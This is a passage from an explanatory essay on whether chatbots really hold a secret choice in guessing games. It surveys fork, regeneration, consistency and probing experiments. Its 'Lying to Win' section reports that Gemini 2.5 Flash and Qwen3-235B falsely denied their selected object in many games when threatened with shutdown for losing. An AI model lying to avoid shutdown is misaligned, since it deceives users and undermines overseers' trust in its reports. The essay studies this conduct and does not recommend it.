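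*What is ChatGPT thinking*, a 2023 blog post from the company Fiddler AI, describes an early test of this kind. The tester restricted GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to the single most probable token at each step. In the first game the object was a computer, and repeating the same questions always led to a computer. When the tester went back and asked something different, the object changed. In three more games the tester asked what the object was, then rewound the conversation and guessed that object, and each time the model said the guess was wrong. The model also tended to answer "yes", so the tester could often steer it towards a particular object. For example, asking whether the object could travel between planets helped turn it into a spacecraft.

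Kuhn reports a similar result with newer models in the 2026 essay *There is no one there*. At temperature zero, a Mistral model said it had secretly chosen a whole number between 1 and 100. Kuhn then continued the conversation in two ways. In one, the model said the number was greater than fifty, and in the other it said the number was fifty or less. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same. These are a few games with a few models, but one pair of conflicting answers is enough to show that temperature zero doesn't by itself give a chatbot a fixed number.

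Determinism doesn't rule out a commitment either. A commenter on Kuhn's essay pointed out that a network could easily pick a number in an early layer and refer back to it at later positions. Because the cache is a function of the text, this would be a more elaborate version of counting letters. The same preceding text would always produce the same number, and every later answer could use it. Another commenter noted that if the number first appears in a late layer, only the layers after that can read it at later positions, which leaves few layers for working out whether it is, say, a multiple of seven. The theorem doesn't settle whether trained networks do anything like this internally.

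#### Other wordings and other random numbers

The tendency also has to hold when the question is reworded. At temperature zero, "What is it?" and "I give up, which animal was it?" are different inputs. Each has a fixed reply, but nothing in the arithmetic makes the two replies agree. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit for their own measure, which depends on how the researcher words the answer, and they decline to call it a measure of belief.

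Dispositional commitment is therefore a matter of degree. A chatbot playing a game about the capital of France is almost completely committed, since it will name Paris after nearly any sequence of questions. A chatbot that names a tortoise in reply to one exact sentence, but other animals when the wording changes slightly, is barely committed at all. If a chatbot named the tortoise in every ordinary wording, still named it after further questions, and answered all those questions as a tortoise requires, the objection would succeed. It would make little sense to say that such a chatbot had no answer just because nobody could find a record of it choosing one.

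A fixed seed does less than temperature zero to give the chatbot a commitment. Suppose the next two random numbers are 0.62 and 0.17, and the model gives a piano a probability of 0.5, a clock 0.3 and a kettle 0.2. If the object is the next token, 0.62 selects the clock. If the chatbot says "well" first, that word uses up the 0.62, and 0.17 selects the piano. The seed is like a list of dice rolls made before the game. The list fixes the outcome of each possible course of play, but the network never receives it and so can't use it to answer questions.

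One could also reply that, in practice, deployed systems don't always repeat themselves at temperature zero, because other users' requests can affect the rounding. This matters most when two objects are almost equally likely, as they may well be for a chatbot that has chosen nothing. But this is the weakest of the replies. Engineers can make the arithmetic repeatable, though the system then runs more slowly, and Kuhn checked that the Mistral model did repeat itself. Even on perfectly repeatable hardware, a chatbot whose object depended on the next question would still lack a commitment.

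### Is it fair to rewind a chatbot?

Kuhn remarks that nobody can play through alternative histories with a person, so regeneration might hold chatbots to a standard that people would also fail. One commenter on the essay compares the chatbot to someone who wakes up with no memory of the previous day and reads a transcript in which they said they had thought of a number. If asked for the number, they could only invent one. Replaying that morning several times with small disturbances might produce different numbers, even though the person had chosen one the day before.

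Whether the comparison counts against the test depends on what the test removes. A fair replay has to restore the player's complete state, meaning everything at that moment that can affect what the player does next. If a person has thought of a tortoise, that state includes their memory of doing so. Restoring only what they said aloud would erase the memory and then treat its absence as a failing on their part.

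The complete state of a transcript-only agent is the text and whatever the software can recompute from it. Regeneration restores all of this. The chatbot is like the person with amnesia at every turn of an ordinary game, even when nobody presses the button, so the test is fair to it. A person restored with their memory intact would name the tortoise again, but the chatbot may not.

To test for a commitment, the experimenter has to restore the state and then change something that shouldn't matter to a host who has already chosen, such as the random numbers, the wording or the next question. For example, someone who is thinking of a tortoise will still name it if a door slams just before the question. Restoring the state is not enough by itself. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a person restored exactly and asked exactly the same question would give the same answer, whether they had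 chosen it earlier or made it up on the spot. This is Zhang and colleagues' point about temperature zero, applied to people.

Shkolnikov ran a replay test of this kind, saving the model's state once and restoring it before each question so that no question could affect the others. Both models passed when their instructions contained a secret. Shkolnikov also had a model draw an option at random and left that option in the text. The model's later answers matched the draw in about 99% of cases. A language model can therefore pass a replay test when its restored state contains a choice.

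The test is unfair if it goes back too far or restores too little. Regenerating the reply "I have thought of an animal" returns the host to a moment before the choice, when a person might also pick something else. Some newer systems keep hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, so a replay of such a system has to include that reasoning. If a tester rebuilds the conversation from the visible messages alone, any animal recorded in the hidden reasoning is lost, and the chatbot is in the position of the person who woke up without a memory.

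## What happens when the reply is regenerated or the conversation is forked

A tester can regenerate the reply to a question, or run a fork test, which copies the conversation at one point and asks a different question in each copy. Several groups published such tests in 2026, all using guessing games.

### The same question sixteen times

Tufino's classroom game is a web application that allows ten questions instead of twenty. The instructions tell the model that it is thinking of an object but don't name one. Students must finish a game before the application unlocks the controls for going back to an earlier question and asking it again.

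In Tufino's example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had established that its object was man-made. It then answered "yes" to "Is it relatively small?", and the game ended with a lamp. The player went back and asked the size question 16 times from the same history, getting 14 "yes" answers and 2 "no" answers. The player continued from the second "no", which was the last of the 16 answers. This time the object was not fixed in place, carried people and had four wheels, and the game ended with a car.

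The split between "yes" and "no" is weak evidence by itself, because "relatively small" is vague and someone thinking of a floor lamp could fairly give either answer. Tufino notes that the answers are steadier when the question is clear-cut, such as whether the object is man-made. The two endings are better evidence, because both games had the same opening and a host who had picked a lamp or a car at the start could not honestly have reached both.

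Tufino chose this single game to illustrate the point for teachers. It also shows how easily a casual test could miss the effect. If the chance of a "no" is 1 in 8, as the sample suggests, a user who regenerates the answer ten times will see only "yes" about 26% of the time. That chance is itself a rough estimate, since the 16 draws are compatible with anything from about 2% to 38%.

In workshops, teachers who had just watched a game branch often asked how the model picks an object at the beginning. The assumption that it must pick one seems hard to give up.

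### A different question in each copy

Baldelli and colleagues turned the fork into a repeatable test. A simple program plays the guesser, either in Hangman or in the medical game where the chatbot plays a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns, the tester copies the conversation. In one copy, it asks the chatbot to reveal the secret. It then tests five candidates, the revealed answer and four alternatives that also fit everything the chatbot has said, by asking about each in a separate copy, for example "Is the secret word 'planet'?"

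The rival answers in Hangman come mainly from a database of English words, filtered by length and by the letters the chatbot has confirmed or ruled out. In the medical game, they come mainly from a dataset of illnesses and symptoms. The chatbot passes if it says "yes" to the answer it revealed and "no" to the four rivals.

Baldelli and colleagues tested two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, at a temperature of 0.3. All four models can produce hidden reasoning, but in this condition the software discarded it after each turn, so they were transcript-only agents. Each model played each game 50 times.

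| Model | Passed in Hangman | Passed in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 12% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 14% |

A score of 2% is one game out of 50. The timing of the fork made little difference. GPT-OSS 120B passed between 8% and 18% of its Hangman games when the fork came after two, four, six or eight turns.

The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out a transcript-only agent that works out a fixed secret from the wording of the conversation, like the host that counts letters. These results indicate that the four models don't do this reliably.

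#### Four ways to fail

Baldelli and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds. Suppose the chatbot has shown six blanks, the guesser has tried H, X, Y and B without success, and the chatbot reveals PLANET in the first copy. The other candidates are GARDEN, SILENT, MARKET and FOREST. The last two columns of the table give the results expected from a perfect deferring host, who draws a fresh word for every question, assuming that all the words that still fit are equally likely.

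| Result | Example | Deferring host, 5 words fit | Deferring host, 100 words fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | "Yes" to PLANET only | 8% | 1% |
| Over-confirmation | "Yes" to PLANET and GARDEN | 12% | under 0.1% |
| State substitution | "No" to PLANET, "yes" to GARDEN | 47% | 4% |
| All denial | "No" to all five | 33% | 95% |
| Leakage | PLANET appears in the conversation before the reveal | 0% | 0% |

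Under these assumptions, a deferring host fails the test at least 92% of the time.

The table also affects how to read the failures. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, especially in the medical game, and Baldelli and colleagues suggest that it tends to reject everything when it is unsure of the secret. But a deferring host would also deny all five if many words still fit, even without being especially cautious. The low temperature makes this more likely. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 20%, sampling at a temperature of 0.3 reduces that to about 1%.

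Over-confirmation is harder to explain this way. GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in Hangman, and this was its main kind of failure wherever the conversation was forked. The secret can't be both PLANET and GARDEN, so if a model followed the mixture formula, its "yes" probabilities for the five words would add up to no more than 100%, and it would say "yes" in at most one copy on average. A model that regularly confirms two or more probably tends to agree with whatever the guesser proposes, in addition to having no fixed word.

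Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness in the medical game before anyone asked. Baldelli and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards openness and helpfulness. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

#### Passing by having a favourite

A chatbot could also pass without having chosen anything, if it strongly favours one answer. For example, if it gives PLANET a probability of 90% and the other four words 2.5% each, it will pass about 73% of the time even if it draws a new word in every copy.

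When asked to reveal the secret word in Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B tended to name "planet", GPT-OSS 20B "python" and Qwen3 235B "apple". In the medical game, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B both leaned towards sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, although the instructions asked for a random condition. This preference may help explain why GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of its medical games. It can't fully explain the result, because the same model favoured one answer even more strongly in Hangman and passed only 12% of those games. The guessers may have ruled out "planet" early, and the model's tendency to confirm several words would have lowered its score anyway.

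Baldelli and colleagues also attached four existing memory systems to the models, which save notes about a conversation and retrieve the relevant ones later. With them, the models passed between 0% and 14% of Hangman games, about the same as without them. The notes recorded things like the user's wish to guess the letter H, but they couldn't record a secret that the model had never written down. Results in the medical game were more mixed. One combination of model and memory system passed half of its games, but this is hard to interpret because the model had a favourite illness.

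### Asking for the target after every turn

A single fork shows what a chatbot would answer at one moment. Luo and colleagues forked the game after every turn and asked the copy which of ten candidates the model had selected, which let them follow the answer through the game. Another model asked the yes/no questions in the main game, which included nothing from the copies.

In one version the candidates were numbers between 0 and 99, and in the other they were words for things, each with a list of attributes. Luo and colleagues measured how often the answer in the side copy changed from one turn to the next, which they call the drift rate. They also counted the dialogues in which the answer changed at least once.

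| Model | Numbers: drift rate | Numbers: dialogues with a change | Words: drift rate | Words: dialogues with a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 100% | 23% | 100% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 95% | 11% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 100% | 38% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 12% | 100% |

The models in this table ran at temperature zero, so randomness in their own sampling can't explain the changes. Luo and colleagues also tested three of these models in versions that reason before answering. The drift rate was higher with reasoning in some cases and lower in others, but not all of those versions could run at temperature zero, so sampling may account for some of the difference.

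The samples were small. Seed-1.6's 95% is 95.24% before rounding, which is what 20 out of 21 dialogues would give. Many dialogues also shared their opening turns, because Luo and colleagues generated them as branches of a tree. The differences between models may therefore mean little. The drift rate also depends heavily on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a new target after every turn in the number game but after only about one turn in eight in the word game.

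The target a model would name can change in two ways. The model may give an answer that rules out the target it would have named a moment earlier, like the chatbot that would have named a salmon but then said its animal had legs. Or the old target may still fit all the answers, but the extra text leads the model to name another. The drift rate includes both kinds of change. Commitment requires a single target that persists and guides all the replies, and there was none in either case.

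GPT-4o changed its target in every dialogue. The model that Luo and colleagues used as a judge still found no contradictions in its answers, so a person playing against it would have had no reason to suspect that the target had changed.

### Deferred commitment

Luo and colleagues describe their results as drift in a goal that the model had secretly selected. Shkolnikov objects that the model may never have selected a goal, and uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a choice the model reports later as evidence that it had already made that choice. The term refers to the researcher's mistake, not to a chatbot putting off its decision.

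People can make the same mistake about a model's reasons. Shkolnikov let the program draw an option, put that option into the conversation, and then asked the model why it had chosen it. The explanations fitted whichever option the program had drawn. So a sensible explanation is no evidence that the model had that reason, or had chosen that option, before the draw.

#### A probe with something to find

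Shkolnikov's experiment, which tested Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with ten numbered options, also checks whether this kind of questioning gives consistent answers when a choice is present. The test program wrote the conversation itself, including the model's "DONE" reply and five questions with their answers. It asked for the choice at six points, from before the first question to after the last.

When the text contained no choice, the answers changed from one point to another, much as they had for Luo and colleagues. When the instructions stated the secret choice, the drift rate fell almost to zero. Each option also had a two-digit value, such as 84 for option 8. When the program asked for the value of the stated choice instead of its number, both models gave the correct value in all 160 cases.

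The wording of the question also mattered less when there was a choice to report. Luo and colleagues had told their models in advance that a special user would ask for the target, and that the model should then set aside its other instructions. Shkolnikov tried this wording too and found that it affected the answers mainly when the text contained no choice. (An earlier analysis had pointed to a broader effect, but it compared mismatched records, and Shkolnikov retracted it.)

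This is good evidence that the instability in such tests doesn't come from the questioning alone, since the same questioning produced stable answers once the text contained a choice. But the experiment can't show whether a choice guides a model's replies during a game, because the program wrote all the yes/no answers. The model's task was also easy when its answers were stable, since it only had to read a sentence in its instructions. Shkolnikov therefore concludes only that a later report can't establish that a hidden choice existed, not that models are unable to keep one.

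Luo and colleagues' measurements still count against dispositional commitment, because their models had no stable tendency to name one target.

Baldelli and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to the same objection, because we can recognize a failure without believing any one report. If a chatbot reveals PLANET in one copy of the conversation and confirms GARDEN in another, at least one answer can't describe an earlier choice. A pass is easier to misread as proof that the secret existed from the start.

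A chatbot's statement that it had no secret word calls for the same caution as its claim to have one. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues interrupted Hangman games with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and asked whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation. All three replied that it wasn't. But the question had invited them to say they had no word, so their replies may just reflect the prompt. The summary of Gemini's reasoning, which shows GALAXY in one turn and JUNGLE in the next, is better evidence because it was produced during the game.

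### Forks with the object already in the text

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used a fork test for a different purpose, to catch chatbots lying about an object they had selected. The chatbot picks from a list of three to five objects, such as an apple, a banana, an orange and a pear. It first answers general questions that don't narrow the list, such as whether the object is edible. The tester then copies the conversation once for each object and asks in each copy whether that object is the selected one. If the chatbot says "no" in every copy, the game counts as deceptive.

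The researchers ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. Each model played 300 games in each condition, covering every possible order of the objects in ten lists. The conditions differed only in what the instructions added about losing:

| Model | No threat | Losing defined as hearing its object guessed | Threat of shutdown for losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
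| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0.3% | 42.0% |

The zeros in the left-hand column don't contradict the other fork tests, because the object in these games was in the context all along. The instructions required the model to fill in separate fields for its selected object, its reasoning and its answer at every turn, and each copy of the conversation included the earlier fields. Marioriyad and colleagues call the selection "latent", but the model had written it down before the fork. The experiment therefore can't show whether a chatbot can keep an object that appears nowhere in its text.

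The measure counts only games in which the chatbot denies everything, so the 0% scores also don't show that the models stuck to the object they had written. A chatbot that said "yes" to the apple in one copy and "yes" to the pear in another would still score 0%, although Baldelli and colleagues would record over-confirmation or state substitution.

The denials are ambiguous too. The model fills in the selected object again in every reply, so it could write "pear" when asked about the apple and "apple" when asked about the pear. Each "no" would then be consistent with the object named in the same reply. This would break the rule against changing the object, but it differs from denying an object while still naming it in the field. The measure uses only the yes/no answers, so it doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

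If the model had not written its object down, an honest host that doesn't choose an object in advance could be counted as lying by the same measure. With three, four or five equally likely objects, a host that picks afresh in each copy of the conversation would deny all of them across the copies 30%, 32% or 33% of the time. This can't explain the effect of the threat, because the models had the same written record in every condition, and Gemini and Qwen3 frequently denied every object only when the instructions mentioned shutdown.

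## Do the answers behave as if one hidden choice lay behind them?

A fork test compares a chatbot's answers across copies of one conversation. Other tests look for patterns that an honest host with a single object in mind could not produce, either over many short games or within one long game.

In *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran three such tests on up to 17 models. Working memory is the ability to briefly hold something in mind and work with it. Psychologists often measure it by showing people a series of items and asking about an earlier one. A language model can pass that kind of test by looking back through its context, so Huang and colleagues designed tasks in which the item to be remembered never appears in the text.

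### Ten chances to say "yes"

In the first task, the user asks the chatbot to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and the chatbot replies that it has. Huang and colleagues wrote both lines. They then asked a single question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?", and started again. They did this 200 times for each of the ten numbers, at temperature 1.

A host who picks 7 in 30% of games and answers honestly will say "yes" to 7 in 30% of games. For each of the other nine numbers, the probability of "yes" also equals the probability that the host picked it. Since the host picks exactly one number per game, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1, however strongly the host favours some numbers.

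| Model | Sum of the ten probabilities |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| o4-mini | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o (May and November 2024 versions), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | 0 |

The models in the bottom row answered "no" all 2,000 times.

With 200 trials per number, chance could explain the gap between 1.085 and 1. But a host can score 1 without picking a number. A host that ignores the number in the question and says "yes" one time in ten scores 10 × 0.1 = 1. The deferring host, which draws a fresh number for each question, also scores 1.

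Huang and colleagues also gave the August version of GPT-4o other ranges of numbers, and its good score turned out to be specific to a few of them:

| Numbers to choose from | Sum |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.18 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.6 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.92 |
| 1 to 9 | 2.025 |
| 1 to 10 | 1.085 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.08 |
| 1 to 30 | 0 |
| 1 to 40 | 0.005 |

An honest host would score about 1 in every row. GPT-4o answered "yes" far too often with three numbers and hardly ever with twenty, so the score of 1.085 is probably a coincidence.

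The individual probabilities are more informative than their sum. Every trial began from the same text, so if that text had determined the number, the chatbot would have said "yes" to that number all 200 times and "no" to the other nine every time. The August version of GPT-4o said "yes" to seven 60.5% of the time, and its probabilities of saying "yes" to the other numbers added up to 0.48. Seven was therefore the number most likely to get a "yes", but the text had not determined the number before the question was asked.

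A sum of 0 shows that the chatbot's answers are not honest reports about one number, because an honest host would have to say "yes" to one of the ten. Huang and colleagues also conclude that the models failed to think of a number, reasoning that models generally follow instructions and don't try to deceive. But a strong habit of saying "no" would produce the same result whether or not there was a number. Any particular guess from 1 to 10 is usually wrong, so a model that always gives the most likely reply to each question will say "no" to all ten.

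The reasoning models in the experiment, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did no better overall than the others. They could not write down a number before claiming to have one, because the experimenters had written that claim for them, so they could pick a number only after seeing the question. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how a reasoning model would do if it wrote down its choice at the start and kept it in the context.

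Huang and colleagues suggest that testers could use the sum to tell machines from people. This test might identify the models in the bottom row, but a program that said "yes" one time in ten would pass it.

### Why seven?

When the models did say "yes", they said it disproportionately often to seven. With larger ranges, GPT-4o's few "yes" answers were mostly for numbers ending in seven, such as 17 and 37.

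People have a similar habit. *Catch-up service*, an issue of a journalist's newsletter, describes experiments by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka. People choosing from ten numbers picked seven almost three times as often as chance would predict, but when the range was 6 to 15, only 17% picked it. This suggests that seven's appeal depends on the alternatives.

Language models could have picked up the habit from human text, but *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, also creates and strengthens such number habits.

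Newer models have number preferences too. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, and found that they preferred larger numbers and primes, with win rates of 64% to 73% for primes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini also avoided multiples of ten. These are openly stated preferences, not secret choices in a game, but a model with strong preferences can look as though it has made a hidden choice when it is only naming a favourite.

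### Up to 250 comparisons

The second task is a long version of twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, then answers questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. Each question is about volume, length, weight, density or hardness, and uses an object from a list ranked by that property. A program checks the answers against the rankings and stops the game at the first contradiction or after 250 questions.

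GPT-4o lasted 74.6 questions on average and finished 27 of 200 games. GPT-4o mini finished none. Huang and colleagues argue that a person would just compare each new object with the one they had picked, whereas a model that has not picked an object has to make every answer fit all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on.

They also ran GPT-4o with extra help, and the results undermine this explanation:

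| Help given to GPT-4o | Games finished without a contradiction |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| The correct rankings | 3% |
| The name of its object, repeated with every question | 21% |
| Both | 27.5% |

In the last two rows, GPT-4o didn't have to choose an object, because each question came with a statement of which object it was thinking of. It still contradicted itself in more than 70% of games, so those contradictions can't come from a failure to choose.

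Many of the contradictions probably come from faulty comparisons. Suppose the object is a bicycle. If the chatbot correctly says the bicycle is lighter than a television but later says it is heavier than a refrigerator, the chatbot has contradicted itself even though the object never changed. Some comparisons are also unclear, such as whether a bicycle is denser than wood, since a bicycle is made of metal, rubber and a good deal of air. Stating the object cut the number of games that failed on length from 57 to 21, but the number that failed on density rose from 27 to 55.

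A small chance of contradiction also adds up over a game of 250 questions. If a chatbot has a 1 in 160 chance of contradicting itself on each question, it will finish only 21% of games without a contradiction.

Sampling can also introduce errors, because it sometimes selects the less likely answer. Shkolnikov put a twenty-line equipment log in the context of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 and asked yes/no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. In most cases the models gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. The usual sampling settings often excluded the false answer, but where they left it in, about one sampled answer in five was false.

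None of this shows that GPT-4o had chosen an object when it received no help. A missing choice may well have caused some of the contradictions, since stating the object raised the share of finished games from 13.5% to 21%. With 200 games in each condition, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. But a host with a known object also fails most of the time, so the contradictions alone can't establish that a choice was missing.

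It is also unclear why the rankings on their own made GPT-4o worse. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the task depends on reasoning over long texts, but that doesn't explain why correct information would make the model worse.

### A trick with shuffled numbers

The third task comes from stage magic. The user asks the chatbot to think of four numbers and then rearrange them in its head, following instructions that leave some steps open. At the end, one number remains, and it always matches a number that the chatbot set aside earlier. Here is one way it could go:

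| Instruction | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Think of four numbers | 3 8 5 1 |
| Repeat them | 3 8 5 1 3 8 5 1 |
| Move the first two to the end | 5 1 3 8 5 1 3 8 |
| Put the first three somewhere in the middle | 8 5 5 1 3 1 3 8 |
| Set the first number aside | 5 5 1 3 1 3 8 (and 8 set aside) |
| Put the first number somewhere in the middle | 5 1 5 3 1 3 8 |
| Throw away the first two | 5 3 1 3 8 |
| Move the first number to the end, seven times | 1 3 8 5 3 |
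| Remove the second number and move the first to the end, four times | 8 |

The trick works because the fourth and eighth numbers always match after the repetition. Putting the first three in the middle brings the fourth to the front, where the player sets it aside, and leaves the eighth at the back. The remaining steps don't move the eighth number until the final elimination, which it always survives because of the counts used.

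Huang and colleagues asked each model for the last number and the number it had set aside, and counted how often the two matched in 150 trials. Without written reasoning, the numbers matched in fewer than 6% of trials for most models and in 26% for the best, Llama 3.1 405B. Written reasoning raised the match rate from 2.7% to 32% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 2% to 20.7% for the August version of GPT-4o. Among models trained to reason before answering, the rate was 36% for o4-mini, 96.7% for o3-mini and 100% for DeepSeek-R1.

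A high score on this test doesn't show that the chatbot chose its numbers early. The experimenters also wrote the chatbot's replies before the final question ("Okay! I've got 4 numbers"), and those replies didn't say what the numbers were. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore pick four numbers at the end, write them down and work through the instructions in writing. Its 100% score shows that it can follow the instructions once it has some numbers. Huang and colleagues make a similar point when they call written reasoning a bypass and not an improvement in the model's own memory.

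A low score doesn't clearly show the absence of a choice either, because shuffling eight numbers without writing them down is difficult even for someone who has picked them. A model could also be right by chance if it gave its most common number twice. Seven appeared in about two-thirds of the correct answers from both o1-mini and o4-mini.

Written reasoning also reduced contradictions in Luo and colleagues' guessing game, but it didn't produce a stable choice. In the number version, DeepSeek-v3.1 contradicted itself in 29% of dialogues with reasoning, compared with 81% without it. But the number it named in side copies of the conversation changed after 54% of turns with reasoning, up from 38%. Sampling may explain part of that increase.

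Luo and colleagues also managed to improve stability without improving consistency. They trained Qwen2.5 14B in several ways, using dialogues that contained no contradictions:

| Training | Turns after which the named number changed | Dialogues with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% |
| Imitating the recorded replies | 32% | 14% |
| Keeping the probabilities of the ten numbers close to their initial values | 14% | 100% |

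Although these samples are small, the contrast is large. A chatbot can become much better at avoiding contradictions even though its target keeps changing, or keep a steadier target and still answer the questions badly.

### Twenty questions with a word list

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the difficulty of comparison. The chatbot has to choose a secret word from a list of 80 to 100 nouns. The prompt gives the categories each noun belongs to, and the chatbot must follow them even where they conflict with ordinary usage. To answer "Is it a type of mammal?", it only has to look up its word in the prompt.

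A program asks up to 20 questions and keeps track of the words that still fit. About a fifth of its questions about categories are traps, meaning that earlier answers already determine the reply. The chatbot loses if it contradicts itself. Across 400 games, Gemini 2.0 Pro stayed consistent in 95.5%, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 91.2% and the cheaper Flash-Lite in 82.5%.

These scores look far better than GPT-4o's 13.5% in the longer game, but much of the difference could come from the number of questions. A chatbot that contradicts itself on average once in 125 questions would get through about 13% of 250-question games without a contradiction, and 85% of 20-question games. The lookup table probably raised these scores too.

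Even a chatbot with a perfect score might not have chosen a word, because a host that defers choosing a word never contradicts itself. Badola and colleagues set out to measure logical consistency, and their results are good evidence about it.

Games lasted 6.3 turns on average with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 15.1 with GPT-4o. The program chose its questions by the same rules each time, so the averages should have been close if all three models had picked words evenly from the list and answered correctly. GPT-4o may have favoured words that are hard to isolate, or it may have said "no" too readily, and a "no" often rules out only a few words. Only the second explanation would mean that no single word was guiding the answers, and the averages don't show which explanation is right.

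### Five games with ChatGPT Voice

These experiments on answer patterns used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Their developers have since released much stronger models. There seems to be no published sum-to-one test or 250-question game with the leading text models of late 2026. Stronger models probably make fewer faulty comparisons, but they could do so without making a hidden choice.

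In the most recent measurement, on 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows with ChatGPT Voice as the host. In this game, the host holds a secret five-digit number and scores each guess. ChatGPT ran on a phone beside a laptop, which read the guesses aloud in Turkish. After each answer, a program on the laptop worked out which numbers still fitted everything ChatGPT had said and picked one at random as the next guess.

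The first contradictions in the five games came on turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. Until then, the answers had narrowed the possibilities at about the rate expected from an honest host, so a human player would have had no reason to be suspicious.

The fourth game is the clearest example. After six answers, only 73685 still fitted. The program guessed it, so the only consistent reply was that all five digits were in the right place. ChatGPT said that two were in the right place and the other three were not in the number. When the game ended, it gave its number as 34785. That number has the 8 and the 5 in the same places as the guess, but it also contains the 7 and the 3, so the reply was wrong for that number too.

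In the first four games, ChatGPT named a valid number at the end, but those numbers conflicted with 22 of the 26 scores it had given. In the fifth, it gave the same score five times in a row and finally said it had forgotten its number.

Faulty scoring could have caused some of these contradictions, just as faulty comparisons did in the 250-question game. Comparing two five-digit numbers position by position is harder than answering yes or no. But if ChatGPT had been using the numbers it named at the end, it would have scored about 85% of the guesses wrongly. Telling ChatGPT a number at the start and having it score the same guesses would test how plausible that error rate is, but the five games included no such control.

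Kocakir and Ugurdag compared the games with their simulated hosts that respect the earlier answers on only some turns. A host that does so about 30% of the time matched best, but anything up to 60% was compatible with the results, and they call the estimate rough. All the games were played on one account on a single day, with ChatGPT's memory feature switched on. A voice model may also perform differently from a text model that has time to reason.

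## Signs of a choice inside the model before it is spoken

Researchers can't easily tell from a chatbot's answers alone whether it has made no choice or whether the test used bad scoring or a faulty comparison. When a model's weights are public, they can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a conversation. If the chatbot has settled on a piano as its hidden answer, researchers might be able to detect that choice in the activations before the chatbot says the word.

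Such a search couldn't find a chance choice that left no trace in the text, because the activations, like the cache, depend only on the text, apart from rounding. But it could still find an object that the network computes from the wording and uses in all its answers, as the letter-counting host does.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a simple formula like the one that Shai and colleagues fitted to find belief states. To detect a property such as "the object is an animal", the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

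score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the activations at one position in the text. Researchers set the w's and b so that the score is high when the property is present.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to look for hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's card in a version of poker. The models could only infer these facts from the play. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers when asked directly.

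But a probe may find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. One method, steering, adds a pattern to the activations, such as the average difference between texts about pianos and texts about clocks. Another, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that patching tests whether the information found by probing plays a causal role. Sobotka and colleagues steered models towards particular beliefs about a game, but this had only a weak effect on the models' moves.

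Changing activations, or steering, is also the only way to add information to the cache that the text doesn't determine. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes how to test for such information by comparing the cache from a steered run with one rebuilt from the same words without steering.

Probes can also reach the right answer indirectly. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used simple worlds described in text to look for signs of the path that a model did not choose. In one version, a probe that identified the chosen path could identify the other by elimination. Similarly, in a guessing game, once the answers have ruled out every animal but the tortoise, a probe that finds "tortoise" may only be detecting a deduction from those answers.

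A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Sion's main probe scored 2%, while a method that used only the text and the observed choice scored 19.5%. Sion does not conclude that the model lacked a representation of the other path, because a different probe might have found one.

### Settling on a verdict before giving it

Zhang and colleagues measured commitment as the model's preference between "yes" and "no" at each point in its working. They calculated this from the model's own probabilities, without a probe. They applied the measure to Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. In the basic task, the model received four numbers and had to say whether their sum was even. It filled in five lines: two partial sums, the total, "even" or "odd", and the verdict.

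Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens between the point where the preference settled for good and the point where the verdict appeared. They also ran a stricter version, with more tightly controlled formatting:

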